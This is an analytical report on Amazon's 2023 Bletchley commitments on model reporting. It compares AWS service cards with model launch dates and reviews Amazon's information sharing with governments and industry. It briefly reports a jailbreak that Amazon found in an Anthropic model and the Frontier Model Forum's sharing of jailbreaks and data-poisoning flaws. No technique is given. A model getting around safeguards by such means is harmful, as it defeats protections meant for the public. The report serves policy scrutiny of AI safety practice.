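# Amazon's 2023 Bletchley commitments on model reporting and information sharing

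## What the UK asked for and what Amazon wrote in October 2023

On 27 October 2023 Amazon published an account of its AI safety policies at the request of the UK government, which was about to host the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. One section covered model reporting and information sharing, meaning what a developer tells governments, other companies, customers and the public about its AI models and their risks. Amazon based its answer in that section on AWS AI Service Cards, which are public documents about the AI products of Amazon Web Services (AWS), its cloud-computing business.

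The summit took place on 1 and 2 November. According to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), the summit aimed to identify next steps for the safe development of frontier AI, and on the first day the countries present agreed to the Bletchley Declaration, a statement of shared views on the opportunities and risks. The government used "frontier AI" to mean highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day.

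In September the Technology Secretary, Michelle Donelan, asked leading AI companies to set out their safety policies. The UK government's press release *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies* (27 October) lists six that did so: Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta. The UK government's *Policy Updates* (2023), an archived page from the summit website, also links to one from Inflection. Donelan's request covered nine areas: responsible capability scaling (managing risk as models grow more capable), model evaluations and red teaming (testing a system by attacking it), model reporting and information sharing, security controls, vulnerability reporting, identifiers of AI-generated material, research on risks, monitoring of misuse, and controls on training data.

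The companies answered voluntarily. On the same day their answers came out, the UK government published its own paper on the nine areas, *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023). It described the paper as a potential menu, with each company best placed to judge which practices applied to it. Amazon was answering the questions it had received in September, and nothing in its submission endorses or commits to the government's list of practices. The list is still a fair standard for what good reporting might look like.

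### The practices on the UK list

The list contains three practices under model reporting. In one, the UK government suggested that companies send the relevant authorities information that isn't specific to any one model: how they assess and mitigate risk, how their internal governance works, and what security or safety incidents and near-misses they have had. It also suggested that they update the governance information regularly, for example every 12 months.

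Another concerns specific frontier models. Before training, the developer would give government authorities a high-level description of the model, its planned computing power and data, evidence from smaller models, and a justification of why the training run poses no unacceptable risk. During training, it would report significant changes, including any dangerous capabilities that had emerged and whether it had expected them. "At the point of deployment", it would share details of the model, its risks and the steps taken to reduce them with both governments and the wider public. The authorities could receive the full version, while the public would get a transparency report, such as a model card, without commercially sensitive details or anything that exposed the model's weaknesses.

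Those words about deployment set a standard of timeliness that Amazon's own text lacks, since they call for the information to be available when the model is deployed. The heading of the same practice is slightly stricter and uses "before deployment". When deployment happens is open to argument, because the government did not define the word among its key terms. In its discussion of capability scaling, it treated small-scale release, even internal use, as one stage of deployment and public release through a programming interface as a larger one. A model that selected customers are trying out is deployed on a broad reading, but not on a narrower one that counts only general release.

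The remaining practice is to give different audiences different amounts of detail. Governments would receive complete information, other developers a more limited version, and independent evaluators whatever they need for their tests. Downstream users would receive more general material, and the public the most general. The UK government recognised an obstacle, which was that some of the authorities that should receive these reports were still under development. It also noted that frontier developers already used model cards, while other practices on the list were for future consideration.

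### Service cards and the Titan models

A model card is a short public report on an AI model's uses, performance and limits. Researchers including Margaret Mitchell and Timnit Gebru, who then worked at Google, introduced the idea in 2018, according to *Amazon introduces service cards to enhance responsible AI*. AWS launched its version, AI Service Cards, on 30 November 2022 (AWS, 2022). The first three cards covered the face-matching feature of Amazon Rekognition, the identity-document reader in Amazon Textract, and the US English batch transcription service of Amazon Transcribe.

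The change of name reflects a difference in scope. Charrington (2023), in *Service Cards and ML Governance with Michael Kearns*, described service cards as Amazon's version of model cards, covering a whole system instead of a single model. That distinction has some meaning for face matching, because a customer buys a finished service in which the model is one component. It means less when the "service" is itself a general-purpose model, and AWS's later documentation combines the two terms. AWS's *Titan Text Embeddings V2* refers readers to "the model/service card" for more on the model's development.

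*Amazon to warn customers on limitations of its AI* (Dastin and Dave, 2022) noted that IBM had published similar warnings years before Amazon did. The Gartner analyst Svetlana Sicular told VentureBeat that Amazon was catching up with its competitors. Michael Kearns, a University of Pennsylvania professor who also works with Amazon, told Dastin and Dave that the decision followed privacy and fairness audits of the company's software. He said the most important part of the launch was the commitment to issue cards "on an ongoing basis and an expanded basis". In the same report, Jessica Newman of the University of California, Berkeley, objected to relying on companies' goodwill for basic facts about influential systems and called for more industry standards.

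By October 2023 Amazon also had general-purpose models of its own to document, the Titan family. Titan Text writes and summarises text on instruction, and Titan Embeddings turns text into numbers that a search system can compare. Amazon added the Nova family in December 2024, when AWS (2024) announced service cards for several Nova models. Customers use both families through Amazon Bedrock, a managed service that also offers models from companies such as Anthropic, Cohere and Meta.

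In a preview, a company offers a model for trial, often to selected customers. Once the model is generally available, any eligible customer can use it in production. Bedrock became generally available on 28 September 2023 (AWS, 2023). The embeddings model became generally available the same day (AWS, *Amazon Titan Embeddings is now generally available*, 2023). Titan Text was still in preview when Amazon wrote to the UK government. Amazon (2023) listed it as generally available about a month later, in late November.

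### Amazon's answer, statement by statement

AGORA, an online archive of AI governance documents, preserves the text of Amazon's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) in an unofficial plain-text copy that may lack footnotes and tables. The summit website linked to Amazon's own page for the official version. Each section opens with the government's question. For model reporting, the government asked Amazon how much detail it shares, with whom and why, and how it determines that the information is accurate and as informative as possible for its audience.

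Amazon began by describing what it was already doing. It said it was offering Titan Text to select customers as a limited preview, which let it gather feedback on the models' performance and on how to support the range of uses that might arise after general availability.

Any later judgement of Amazon depends mostly on the next sentence, in which the company wrote that it was "incorporating lessons from the preview period to develop an AI Service Card" for its Titan models, one that would account for customer needs. This describes work in progress. Amazon did not write that it would publish the card by any particular date, though a reader can reasonably infer that it intended to publish it. The natural time to expect the card is general availability, which the preceding sentence anticipates. It is also unclear which models Amazon meant. "Our Titan models" could include Titan Embeddings, which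 had left preview a month earlier and which Amazon did not mention in this section.

Writing the card after the trial has some merit, because previews do change products. In VentureBeat's *Amazon Bedrock is now generally available*, AWS vice president Vasi Philomin said that early users of Titan Embeddings had asked for a higher limit on input text, and that the released version had it. A card that described the preview model would have been out of date on that point. But Amazon's format allows for revision. A later card, AWS's *Titan Image Generator* (2024), gives the date of the release it covers and includes a notice that the card will evolve with customer feedback. Amazon could have given preview customers a first version and corrected it afterwards, which would have met even the broad reading of the UK's deployment standard.

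The rest of the section is about service cards in general. Amazon wrote that it had "recently launched" them, though the first three were almost eleven months old, and described them as a single place for customers and the broader AI community to find information on intended uses, limitations, design choices and deployment. Most of this wording comes nearly unchanged from the November 2022 blog post in which AWS introduced the cards. That post ended with a section headed "a new resource—and an ongoing commitment" and a statement that the cards would continue to evolve and expand. Amazon left both out of its model-reporting answer to the UK government, so in this respect the 2022 post is more of a promise than the 2023 submission.

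Amazon then set out the four parts of a card:

1. an overview of the service's key operational features;
2. intended use cases and limitations, to help customers judge whether the service suits their application;
3. design considerations, among them Amazon's testing method, fairness and bias, explainability and expected performance, with example results on one evaluation dataset;
4. best practices for deployment and for improving performance.

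The form suits a narrow service well. AWS's blog post gave the example of a company that wants to transcribe an international neuroscience conference. The company would learn from the transcription card that the service handles general vocabulary, and would know to add its own scientific terms. The second part has much more to cover for a general-purpose text model. One later card, AWS's *Titan Text Premier*, lists six core capabilities, from dialogue to orchestration, that serve "a wide range of potential application domains".

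Of the items the UK government suggested for the point of deployment, the four parts cover the model's description, advice on appropriate use, and limitations. They do not expressly include the results of tests for dangerous capabilities, the independence of the testers, the model's risks before and after safety measures, or plans for monitoring after release. Amazon discussed testing and monitoring elsewhere in its submission, but only as company processes, and did not commit to publishing the findings for each model.

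Nearly everything in the section describes existing practice. Amazon presents the Titan card as an intention. The section makes no firm promises, in the sense of statements specific enough for an outsider to tell later whether Amazon kept them on time.

### Audiences and accuracy

The government's question mentioned governments, other AI labs, downstream users and online platforms as possible recipients of information. Amazon's model-reporting section covers customers and the wider AI community. Some of what that section leaves out appears elsewhere in the submission, so the comparison below draws on all of it.

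| Audience | What the UK list suggests | What Amazon described |
|---|---|---|
| Governments | Complete information on risk management, incidents and specific models | No channel for reporting on its models |
| Other AI developers | Lessons from risk assessments, some details of incidents | An intention to join cross-industry sharing programmes; possible sharing of anonymised data from Bedrock's content filters with companies whose models run there |
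| Independent third parties | What they need for evaluation and audit, case by case | Outside red-teaming of its models, with no account of the information testers receive |
| Downstream users | Specific information, such as prohibited uses | Service cards, a Titan card in development, a policy on responsible use |
| The public | General summaries of risks, incidents and evaluation results | Service cards and security bulletins |

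In its section on vulnerability reporting, Amazon wrote that it was "committed to working with industry peers" and intended to join cross-industry programmes that share threat intelligence about potential frontier safety risks. "Committed" is stronger than any wording in the model-reporting section, but it refers to cooperation in general. Amazon named no programme and gave no date for joining one.

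The UK also raised disclosure to governments in its question about capability scaling, where it asked companies to state the conditions under which they would disclose a risk. Amazon replied that measuring frontier capabilities was an evolving science and that, according to its current evaluations, Titan posed no added safety risk compared with a baseline such as internet access alone. That could be a reason for having little to report, but Amazon did not say so, and the UK's list includes governance and incident reports that would be useful even for a low-risk model. Elsewhere Amazon mentioned its work with the US standards body NIST and its engagements with the White House and the United Nations. These contacts concerned policy and technical standards, and Amazon did not describe them as a way to share information about particular models.

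Amazon partly answered the question about accuracy. Drawing on preview feedback helps make a card informative to its readers, but Amazon did not explain who checks a card's contents before publication, or whether anyone outside the team that built the service does so. The example test results in each card are evidence of how well the service performs, not of whether the card is accurate.

### The White House commitments of July 2023

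Three months earlier, Amazon had agreed to a text that was more explicit about both reporting and sharing. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists eight voluntary commitments by AI companies. In the second, the companies agreed to work toward sharing information "among companies and governments" about safety risks, dangerous or emergent capabilities, and attempts to get around safeguards, and to set up or join a forum for doing so. In the sixth, they agreed to publish reports on all significant new public model releases within scope. These reports should include the safety evaluations conducted, significant limitations, effects on societal risks such as bias, and the results of adversarial testing.

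Amazon welcomed both commitments in its own statement that July and cited service cards as an example of how it already helped customers understand its AI services. The sixth commitment requires more than a card's four-part format guarantees, especially adversarial test results. It also links reports to releases, but does not specify how soon a report must follow a release.

A scope clause limits how much of this applied to Titan. Where the commitments mention particular models, they cover only generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and the White House listed the models on that frontier: GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and, for images, DALL-E 2. The July 2023 Titan was therefore one of the models a new model had to surpass, and a later Titan would have triggered the reporting commitment only if it surpassed everything on the list, including GPT-4. Unless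 Titan Text was that strong, Amazon could release it without a card and still comply with the sixth commitment.

The second commitment is harder to narrow in this way, because it concerns risks and capabilities in general and arguably does not "mention particular models". On that reading, Amazon was already committed to working toward sharing safety information with governments when the UK asked whom it shared information with. Amazon's October submission cited the White House commitments in the section on identifying AI-generated material, but not in the answer on information sharing.

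## Service cards compared with model launch dates

Amazon set no deadline for its service cards, so whether a card was on time depends on the standard used. A card could be due by general availability or, more strictly, by the first customer access, including previews. Amazon does well by the first standard wherever the dates are clear. It failed the stricter one with Titan Text, the models it had described to the UK government, because customers were already trying them while Amazon was still developing the card.

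### How to date a card

AWS revises its cards in place, and the "current as of" date near the top of each is easy to mistake for the publication date. The video generator Nova Reel launched on 3 December 2024, and AWS announced its card within about a day. The card, *Amazon Nova Reel*, is now dated 16 July 2025, so treating that as the publication date would give a lag of 225 days.

The date line can also make a card look older than it is, because it gives the release date of the model the card covers. AWS could write a card months after a launch and still put the launch date on it. AWS's *Amazon Titan Text Premier* has a date line of 7 May 2024 and a copyright notice of 2025. The date of first publication therefore has to come from outside the card: a launch post that cites it, an AWS announcement or a document history. For Nova 2 Lite and Nova Multimodal Embeddings in the table below, the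 only evidence is the card's own date line, which is weaker.

Listed launch dates can be wrong too. AWS's *Amazon*, the Bedrock user guide page that lists Amazon's own models, gives 31 October 2025 as the launch date of Nova Premier, but the model launched on 30 April 2025. TechTarget's *What Amazon Nova Premier reveals about AI models and agents* fits the earlier date, placing general availability "a few months after" the introduction of the Nova family. A service card published in September 2025 would be over four months late by the April date but early by the October date.

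In the table, "unknown" means that launch posts, AWS announcements and the Bedrock guide leave the date open.

| Model | Preview | General availability | First card | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Titan Text Embeddings | Before 28 September 2023 | 28 September 2023 | Unknown; December 2024 at the latest | Unknown; at most about 14 months |
| Titan Text Lite and Express | Under way on 27 October 2023 | Late November 2023 | Unknown | Unknown |
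| Titan Image Generator | Unknown | Unknown; months before December 2024 | Unknown; December 2024 at the latest | Unknown |
| Titan Text Premier | Unknown | May 2024 | May 2024, with the launch | 0 days |
| Nova Micro, Lite and Pro | None known | 3 December 2024 | December 2024 | About 1 day |
| Nova Canvas | None known | 3 December 2024 | December 2024 | About 1 day |
| Nova Reel | None known | 3 December 2024 | December 2024 | About 1 day |
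| Nova Sonic | Unknown | March 2025, according to the Bedrock guide | Unknown | Unknown |
| Nova Premier | Unknown | 30 April 2025 | Unknown | Unknown |
| Nova Multimodal Embeddings | None known | 28 October 2025 | 28 October 2025, by its date line | Probably 0 days |
| Nova Act | Unknown | About 2 December 2025 | Unknown | Unknown |
| Nova 2 Lite | None known | 2 December 2025 | 2 December 2025, by its date line | Probably 0 days |
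| Nova 2 Sonic | None known | 2 December 2025 | Unknown | Unknown |
| Nova 2 Pro | 2 December 2025 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Nova 2 Omni | About 2 December 2025 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Ergo | None known | 1 December 2026, as a download | Unknown | Unknown |

AWS News' *Announcing Amazon Nova foundation models available today in Amazon Bedrock* (2024) gives the date for the first five Nova models. AWS's *Announcing Amazon Nova 2 foundation models now available in Amazon Bedrock* (2025) covers Nova 2 Lite and the preview of Nova 2 Pro, and the Bedrock guide gives the date for Nova 2 Sonic. Poccia's AWS blog post on Nova 2 Lite ends with a list of launches that includes the Omni preview and Nova Act, which automates tasks in a web browser. Ergo may not be Amazon's only new model of 2026.

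### Cards at general availability

Titan Text Premier is the clearest case of a card published on time, because AWS's May 2024 launch post cited it. In December 2024, AWS announced cards for all five new Nova models within about a day of their launch, a negligible delay for customers who need weeks to build a product on a model. If the date lines are right, Nova Multimodal Embeddings and Nova 2 Lite also had cards at launch. That makes eight of the 19 models in the table with a card at general availability or about a day later. No card for the other eleven can be shown to be late.

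This result is weaker than it sounds because the models with clear dates are probably not typical. When AWS announces a card along with the model, there is a public record of the card's release. If AWS added a card months later without announcing it, the card's date line might be the only visible date, and it would indicate the launch date.

In its December 2024 announcement, AWS also listed cards for Titan Image Generator and Titan Text Embeddings, both of which had been on sale for months. The announcement calls all the cards "new". If that means first published, customers used the embeddings model in production for about 14 months without a card. But "new" could also describe a rewritten card. AWS's *Amazon Titan Image Generator* covers Version 2 of the model, so an earlier card for Version 1 is possible. There is a small hint of one in AWS's card for Titan Text Premier, where the date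 line names the wrong product and gives 7 May 2024 as the date of a Titan Image Generator release. Someone may have copied the line from an existing image-generator card, but the mistake could equally date from 2025, when AWS reissued the Premier card. This evidence doesn't establish that either December card was late.

Titan Text Lite and Express matter most because they were the Titan Text models that became generally available a month after Amazon told the UK government it was developing a card. They very likely had a card before Titan Text Premier did. AWS describes Premier as their successor, and Premier's card includes an example of product descriptions generated "via Titan Text Express", which looks like text left over from a card for the older model. The overview also links to a separate Titan Text page in the responsible-AI part of AWS's website. This evidence doesn't date the earlier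 card, but a card for some Titan text model existed by May 2024, a little over five months after Lite and Express became generally available. Amazon therefore did what it had told the UK government it was doing, but it is unclear whether the card was ready for the November 2023 release.

### Cards at first customer access

Only Titan Text clearly fails the stricter standard, and Amazon documented this in its answer to the UK. Titan Text Embeddings also had early users before its general release, with no sign of a service card.

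The service cards for the first five Nova models satisfy both standards, because these models have no known preview and so launch day was also the first day of customer access. Titan Text Premier's card would also satisfy both if no customers had access to the model before May 2024.

With the second generation of Nova, Amazon again offered its strongest models only in preview. These were Nova 2 Pro, which AWS called its "most intelligent model", and Nova 2 Omni, which can also generate images. Nova 2 Lite had a full release. Early access to Pro and Omni came through Nova Forge, a service that cost $100,000 a year, according to *Amazon Steps Forward*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Neither model has a card with a known date. Customers who pay that much can presumably ask Amazon for documentation in private, and a preview reaches fewer people than a general release.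 But a rule that requires a card only at general availability gives the public the least information about the most capable models while they are in preview. If Amazon withdraws a model before general release, the rule never requires a card. This may have happened with Omni, one of the models that Amazon was winding down by July 2026, according to *Amazon winds down most of its Nova AI models* (Constantin, 2026).

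### What the Nova 2 Lite card contains

A service card published on time is useful only if it contains the right information. AWS's *Amazon Nova 2 Lite* gives customers plenty of practical information about the model, which takes text, images and video as input and produces text. According to the card, the model can take in documents of up to 400 pages or a 90-minute video in one prompt. It supports over 200 languages, but AWS optimised it for 15 and intends its safety guardrails only for those 15. A company with Vietnamese or Swahili users would therefore know that it has to check safety itself.

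AWS advises against relying on the model for medical, legal or financial guidance, and recommends human review for decisions that affect a person's rights or access to essential services. It also warns that customers pay for the model's step-by-step reasoning but cannot read it, which matters to anyone auditing the output. The card covers the model as offered through Bedrock, and some of it does not apply to versions that customers have retrained or to the public website where Amazon (2026) lets people try Nova models for free.

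Three safety results come with numbers:

| Test | Number of prompts | Safe responses |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for harmful content, such as self-harm or animal abuse | 6,400 | Over 98% |
| Toxic prompts, such as gore, insults or hate symbols | 8,500 | Over 95% |
| Attempts to draw out biased answers | 1,400 | 95.8% |

These disclosures go beyond the example results on one dataset that Amazon described in 2023, but they are still hard to interpret. All three sets of prompts are Amazon's own, so outsiders cannot repeat the tests or judge how difficult they were, and the card has no scores for other models. It also omits how often the model refuses harmless requests, which matters because a model that refused everything would score 100% on all three tests. AWS has published such a figure before, in the Nova Reel card, which reports that the system correctly blocked 96.4% of harmful prompts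 and let through 92.1% of harmless ones.

AWS reports other results without numbers. It writes only that Nova models "perform well" on factual accuracy, given the limits of the technology. For robustness, it describes a demanding test, in which the model gets credit for a prompt only if it answers every slightly reworded version correctly, but gives no score. The service card *Amazon Nova Multimodal Embeddings* names public benchmarks for text, images, documents, video and audio but doesn't report how the model did on any of them.

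The thinnest part covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. AWS writes that it sees "no indications" that Nova 2 Lite increases access to information about them, compared with internet searches, science articles and paid experts. Including paid experts makes this a generous baseline, because a model could pass it while giving anyone free answers that previously required hiring a specialist. In 2023, Amazon gave internet access alone as its example of a baseline when it told the UK that Titan posed no added safety risk. The AWS sentence about Nova 2 Lite also appears, with the name changed, in the cards for Nova Reel, which makes videos, and Nova Multimodal Embeddings, which turns content into numbers for search. These systems could contribute to a weapons programme in very different ways, if at all, and the shared wording doesn't show how AWS tested each one.

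Of the information the UK lists for the point of deployment, the card covers what the model is, how to use it and where it falls short, but omits the results of dangerous-capability tests. AWS says outside firms and academics tried to break its models, including on cybersecurity and CBRN, but doesn't name them or report what they found. The card also doesn't compare the model's risks before and after safety measures. AWS partly addresses monitoring by describing automated abuse detection in Bedrock.

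AWS also appears to produce cards by adapting older ones. The Nova Reel card refers back to a "home design use case described above", although its own example is about advertising. In the Titan Text Premier card, parts of three paragraphs are mixed together, and a sentence in which AWS tells customers to arrange human oversight breaks off and continues under the heading on context size. AWS also writes that it trained Nova Multimodal Embeddings on data up to the day of its release, which cannot be literally true. Reusing text probably helps AWS have cards ready on launch day. But the UK had asked how Amazon ensures its information is accurate, and these mistakes suggest that nobody proofread the cards closely.

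### Cards that cover several models

Nova Micro, Lite and Pro share a card, although Micro handles only text and the other two also take images and video. The Bedrock guide links to the same card for Nova Premier, which Amazon built for more complex reasoning, and for Nova Sonic, which holds spoken conversations. Premier and Sonic may also have their own cards. If they don't, a customer building a voice assistant has to rely on a document AWS first wrote for models without speech.

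When one card covers several models, readers may not be able to tell which model a result belongs to. AWS avoids this in the Nova Reel card, which covers two versions, by stating that the safety figures are for Reel 1.1, but users of Reel 1.0 are left with no safety figures. The versions differ in ways that could matter for safety, since 1.0 makes clips of up to six seconds and 1.1 makes videos of up to two minutes.

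Sharing a card between models also makes lateness harder to detect. Suppose AWS added Nova Premier to the existing card in the summer of 2025. The card's first publication date would still be December 2024, months before Premier launched, so Premier would appear to have been documented before its launch. Only a document history would show the relevant date, when the card first covered Premier. Amazon was clearer with the next generation, publishing separate cards for Nova 2 Lite and Nova 2 Sonic.

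### Technical reports and the Nova Premier risk evaluation

Besides the service cards, Amazon published a technical report on the first Nova models in December 2024, which it also presented as a model card, and separate reports on Sonic and Premier in 2025. These reports compare the models' benchmark scores with those of competing models, which the service cards mostly do not. They reduce the harm done by a shared service card, provided that customers know to look for them. The Nova 2 Lite card refers to the Nova technical report.

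Amazon addresses dangerous capabilities in a separate document, the Frontier Model Safety Framework, which it published in February 2025. The framework followed from the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, voluntary pledges that Amazon endorsed at the AI summit in Seoul. It sets capability thresholds for automated AI research, offensive cyber operations, and help with CBRN weapons. Amazon committed to test its frontier models against these thresholds and to deploy a model that crossed one only with adequate safeguards.

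Nova Premier was the first model for which Amazon published a full evaluation under the framework. The company used automated benchmarks, attacks by expert testers and uplift studies, which measure how much better people do at a dangerous task with the model's help. It concluded that Nova Premier was safe to release. The evaluation is much closer to what the UK suggested than anything in the service cards. However, Amazon published it in July 2025, more than two months after the model became generally available on 30 April, and until then outsiders could not examine the detailed evidence behind the decision to release. Amazon could have finished the testing before launch, as its framework requires, and still have missed the UK's deployment standard.

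The timing of such evaluations matters more for Amazon's newest model, Ergo. Constantin reported in July 2026 that the company was winding down most of the Nova family to concentrate on a single frontier model. Amazon released Ergo with open weights on 1 December, so anyone can download the model and run it on their own hardware (Amazon, 2026). In Amazon's own comparison, Ergo scored 74.2% on DeepSWE, a software-engineering benchmark, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, but it trailed both on most other tests. Amazon could argue in 2023 that Titan was too weak to add much risk, but that argument is harder to make about Ergo.

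Amazon has a model card page for Ergo on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, but the dates of any AWS service card or risk evaluation are unknown. The usual service card would also suit Ergo poorly, because some of the safety results in the Nova cards measure the model together with filters that AWS runs, and people who download Ergo can leave such filters out. Amazon cannot recall downloaded copies, so if it published an evaluation two months after release, outside criticism would come too late to change who has the model.

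## Information shared with governments and other companies

Amazon exchanges information about AI risks with competitors and works with governments on standards, but it has no known agreement to let a government test Amazon's models. In 2025 it told Stanford University researchers that it did not coordinate evaluations with any government.

"Sharing" can mean publishing reports for anyone to read, exchanging cyber threat intelligence such as the methods of particular hacking groups, or joining standards bodies, whose members work out how to test AI in general. It can also mean giving a government access to a model or to unpublished test results, which is how officials learn more than the public about that model's dangers.

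| Activity | What Amazon can be shown to do | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing reports | Service cards, technical reports, the Nova Premier risk evaluation | The documents themselves |
| Exchanging threat intelligence | Exchanges with other providers and government agencies; membership of an industry scheme for AI threats | Amazon's own statements; the industry body that runs the scheme |
| Joining standards bodies | Membership of several, and funding for related research | Mostly Amazon's own statements |
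| Giving a government model access or unpublished results | No known case for its own models; one case involving an Anthropic model | Amazon's own statement; press reports |

### Standards work and the Hiroshima report

Amazon joined the US AI Safety Institute Consortium, a group run by the standards body NIST to develop ways of measuring AI safety. Amazon also promised the institute $5 million in cloud computing credits and expressed particular interest in better testing before deployment. But NIST does not evaluate commercial products under the consortium. Membership could therefore help the US government learn how to test models without giving it any information about Titan or Nova.

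On 31 October 2025, Amazon gave a fuller account of its dealings with governments in its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025). The report answers a voluntary questionnaire about AI risk that the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs under the G7's Hiroshima process. It lists Amazon's work with international standards committees, repeats the $5 million pledge and adds £5 million for the Alignment Project, a research programme led by the UK AI Security Institute. These are Amazon's own statements, and the company did not report how much of either sum the recipients had received.

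Amazon also wrote that it shares threat intelligence with other providers and with government agencies, which it didn't name. It said its security team tracks dozens of hacking groups and helps to take down their infrastructure. This work protects Amazon's cloud and its customers, but a government that knows which servers a hacking group uses still doesn't know whether Nova could help that group write malicious code.

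One question in the framework, closely resembling what the UK asked in 2023, is how the company shares the results of its risk evaluations with governments and others. Amazon mentioned "government engagements" among several channels, but its example was the Nova Premier evaluation, which is public. It also described a "structured approach" to informing relevant stakeholders about incidents, but did not name an incident or an authority that had received a report.

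Amazon was more specific about its enterprise customers, who can get further details of its risk management through direct communication and support channels. The UK had wanted governments to receive the most detailed information, but Amazon described offering more detail only to paying customers.

### Government testing of Amazon's models

AWS took part in the Bletchley summit's discussion of government testing. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), issued on 2 November, lists it among ten companies that recognised the importance of working with governments to test the next generation of models. The statement calls for tests before and after deployment and gives governments a growing role in ensuring that outsiders evaluate frontier models developed in their own countries, which for Amazon mainly means the United States. The participants expressed a "shared ambition" to put this into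 practice, but the companies did not promise to hand over any model.

Two years later, Amazon answered a question on this subject for the Foundation Model Transparency Index. Stanford CRFM's *Amazon Transparency Report* gives its reply: "We do not coordinate evaluations with any government entities or AI Safety Institutes." Amazon received the point for this indicator because the index gives credit for disclosure, including disclosure that a company does no such coordination.

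The question covered evaluation after deployment and defined both government and evaluation broadly. Government bodies included national security agencies, national laboratories and international organisations. Evaluation could include showing officials a company's own test results for help in interpreting them. Amazon's answer, if accurate, therefore means that the company was neither testing released models jointly with a government nor taking unpublished results to one for help in interpreting them.

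The answer does not rule out government tests before a model's release, exchanges of threat intelligence, incident reports or later agreements. It is also consistent with Amazon's work with NIST, since a company can help develop testing methods without submitting a model.

Other answers in the same document make government testing before release unlikely, at least for Nova Premier. Amazon named the outside organisations that had evaluated the model by then:

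- ActiveFence and Innodata, which tried to make it misbehave;
- Gomes Group, Nemesys and Deloitte, which assessed chemical, nuclear and biological risks respectively;
- METR, a non-profit that examined its ability to automate AI research;
- Artificial Analysis, which measured its speed.

No government body appears on Amazon's list. Stanford CRFM noted that Amazon had not explicitly called the list complete, but judged it reasonable to read it that way. Amazon gave some outside customers access to Nova Premier in a private trial that lasted four to five weeks before general availability, and could have let government officials test the model during the same period.

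Amazon publishes security bulletins and has a process for outsiders to report weaknesses in its models, but it told Stanford that it does not disclose a protocol for reporting misuse, meaning cases where someone uses a model to cause harm. Its reward programme for security researchers forbids participants from sharing their findings with any third party. Taken literally, this rule would prevent a researcher who found a serious flaw in Nova through the programme from telling a government, and officials would depend on Amazon to pass on the warning.

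### Testing agreements in 2026

The US government's arrangements for testing models expanded after Amazon gave that answer. On 5 May 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the successor to the US AI Safety Institute, signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. The agreements allow the government to test models before and after release, and developers may supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed. CIO Dive reported that the agreements built on earlier ones with OpenAI and Anthropic. Amazon is not among these five companies.

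An agreement like this would be particularly useful for Ergo, Amazon's downloadable model, because a model tested without safeguards is closer to what a determined attacker would have.

Amazon may be taking part in a newer programme without the public knowing. On 2 June President Trump signed an order letting companies voluntarily give the government access to certain frontier models up to 30 days before wider release (Washington Examiner, *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access*, 2026). By early August the White House had finalised a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities (Stanciuc, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, 2026). Later that month, the deputy director of the National Security Agency, which has a key role in the tests, did not say which companies were participating (DiMolfetta, *NSA wants access to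 ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, 2026). Amazon's 2025 answer is too old to show whether officials tested Ergo before its release.

Amazon also did not sign a White House accord on 29 September. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists the signatories as leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI. The accord calls for internal controls, outside auditors and board committees to review their reports, so Amazon's absence is better evidence about its approach to auditing than about what it tells governments.

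A company could have reasons to be cautious about government testing. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that staff at the US centre, by then called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, were reporting informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence. Amazon has not publicly given this as a reason for having no agreement, and its 2025 answer long predates the report.

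### Amazon's warning about an Anthropic model

In June 2026 Amazon gave the US government unpublished safety findings about another company's model, Anthropic's Fable 5. Amazon's researchers were testing the model, which had been released on 9 June, when they found a jailbreak, a way around its safeguards. According to Herrera and Nolan's *The week that changed AI* (2026), the researchers promptly told Anthropic. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then mentioned the problem to White House officials on a call that had been scheduled for another purpose. At the officials' suggestion, he raised it with the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, the same day.

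Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) describes a more deliberate approach, in which Amazon called officials to share a report of its findings. At least five other companies also contacted the administration. By the next evening, the government had imposed export controls on Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5, and Anthropic had taken both offline. Anthropic argued that the jailbreak was relatively simple and that other models allowed the same thing.

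Both accounts rely heavily on unnamed sources, but there is other evidence that Amazon's report exists. Anthropic showed it to Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, who told Axios that the government's response seemed out of proportion to the report's contents. Amazon said only that governments often ask for its advice on security risks and that "we don't share the details of these discussions", so it could also have discussed Nova in private.

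The episode shows that Amazon can get a safety finding to a competitor and to senior officials within days. It is weaker evidence of how Amazon would handle bad news about its own models. Amazon had something to lose as a major investor in Anthropic, but a warning about Nova would also have invited restrictions on a product Amazon makes and sells under its own name. The UK's 2023 questions were about this harder case, in which a developer discloses information about its own models.

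### The Frontier Model Forum agreement

Amazon has a standing arrangement with other companies through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of the most advanced models. The Forum announced on 20 May 2024 that Amazon and Meta had joined, almost seven months after Amazon told the UK that it intended to join cross-industry sharing programmes, without giving a date.

Joining did not immediately give Amazon a formal way to exchange sensitive information. The Forum announced its members' voluntary sharing agreement on 28 March 2025, ten months later. As set out in the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*, it covers three kinds of information:

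1. vulnerabilities and exploitable flaws, such as jailbreaks or data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the material used to train a model;
2. threats of unauthorised access to models or manipulation of them, including who the attackers might be and how they operate;
3. capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with chemical or biological weapons, offensive hacking, or a model's ability to act autonomously.

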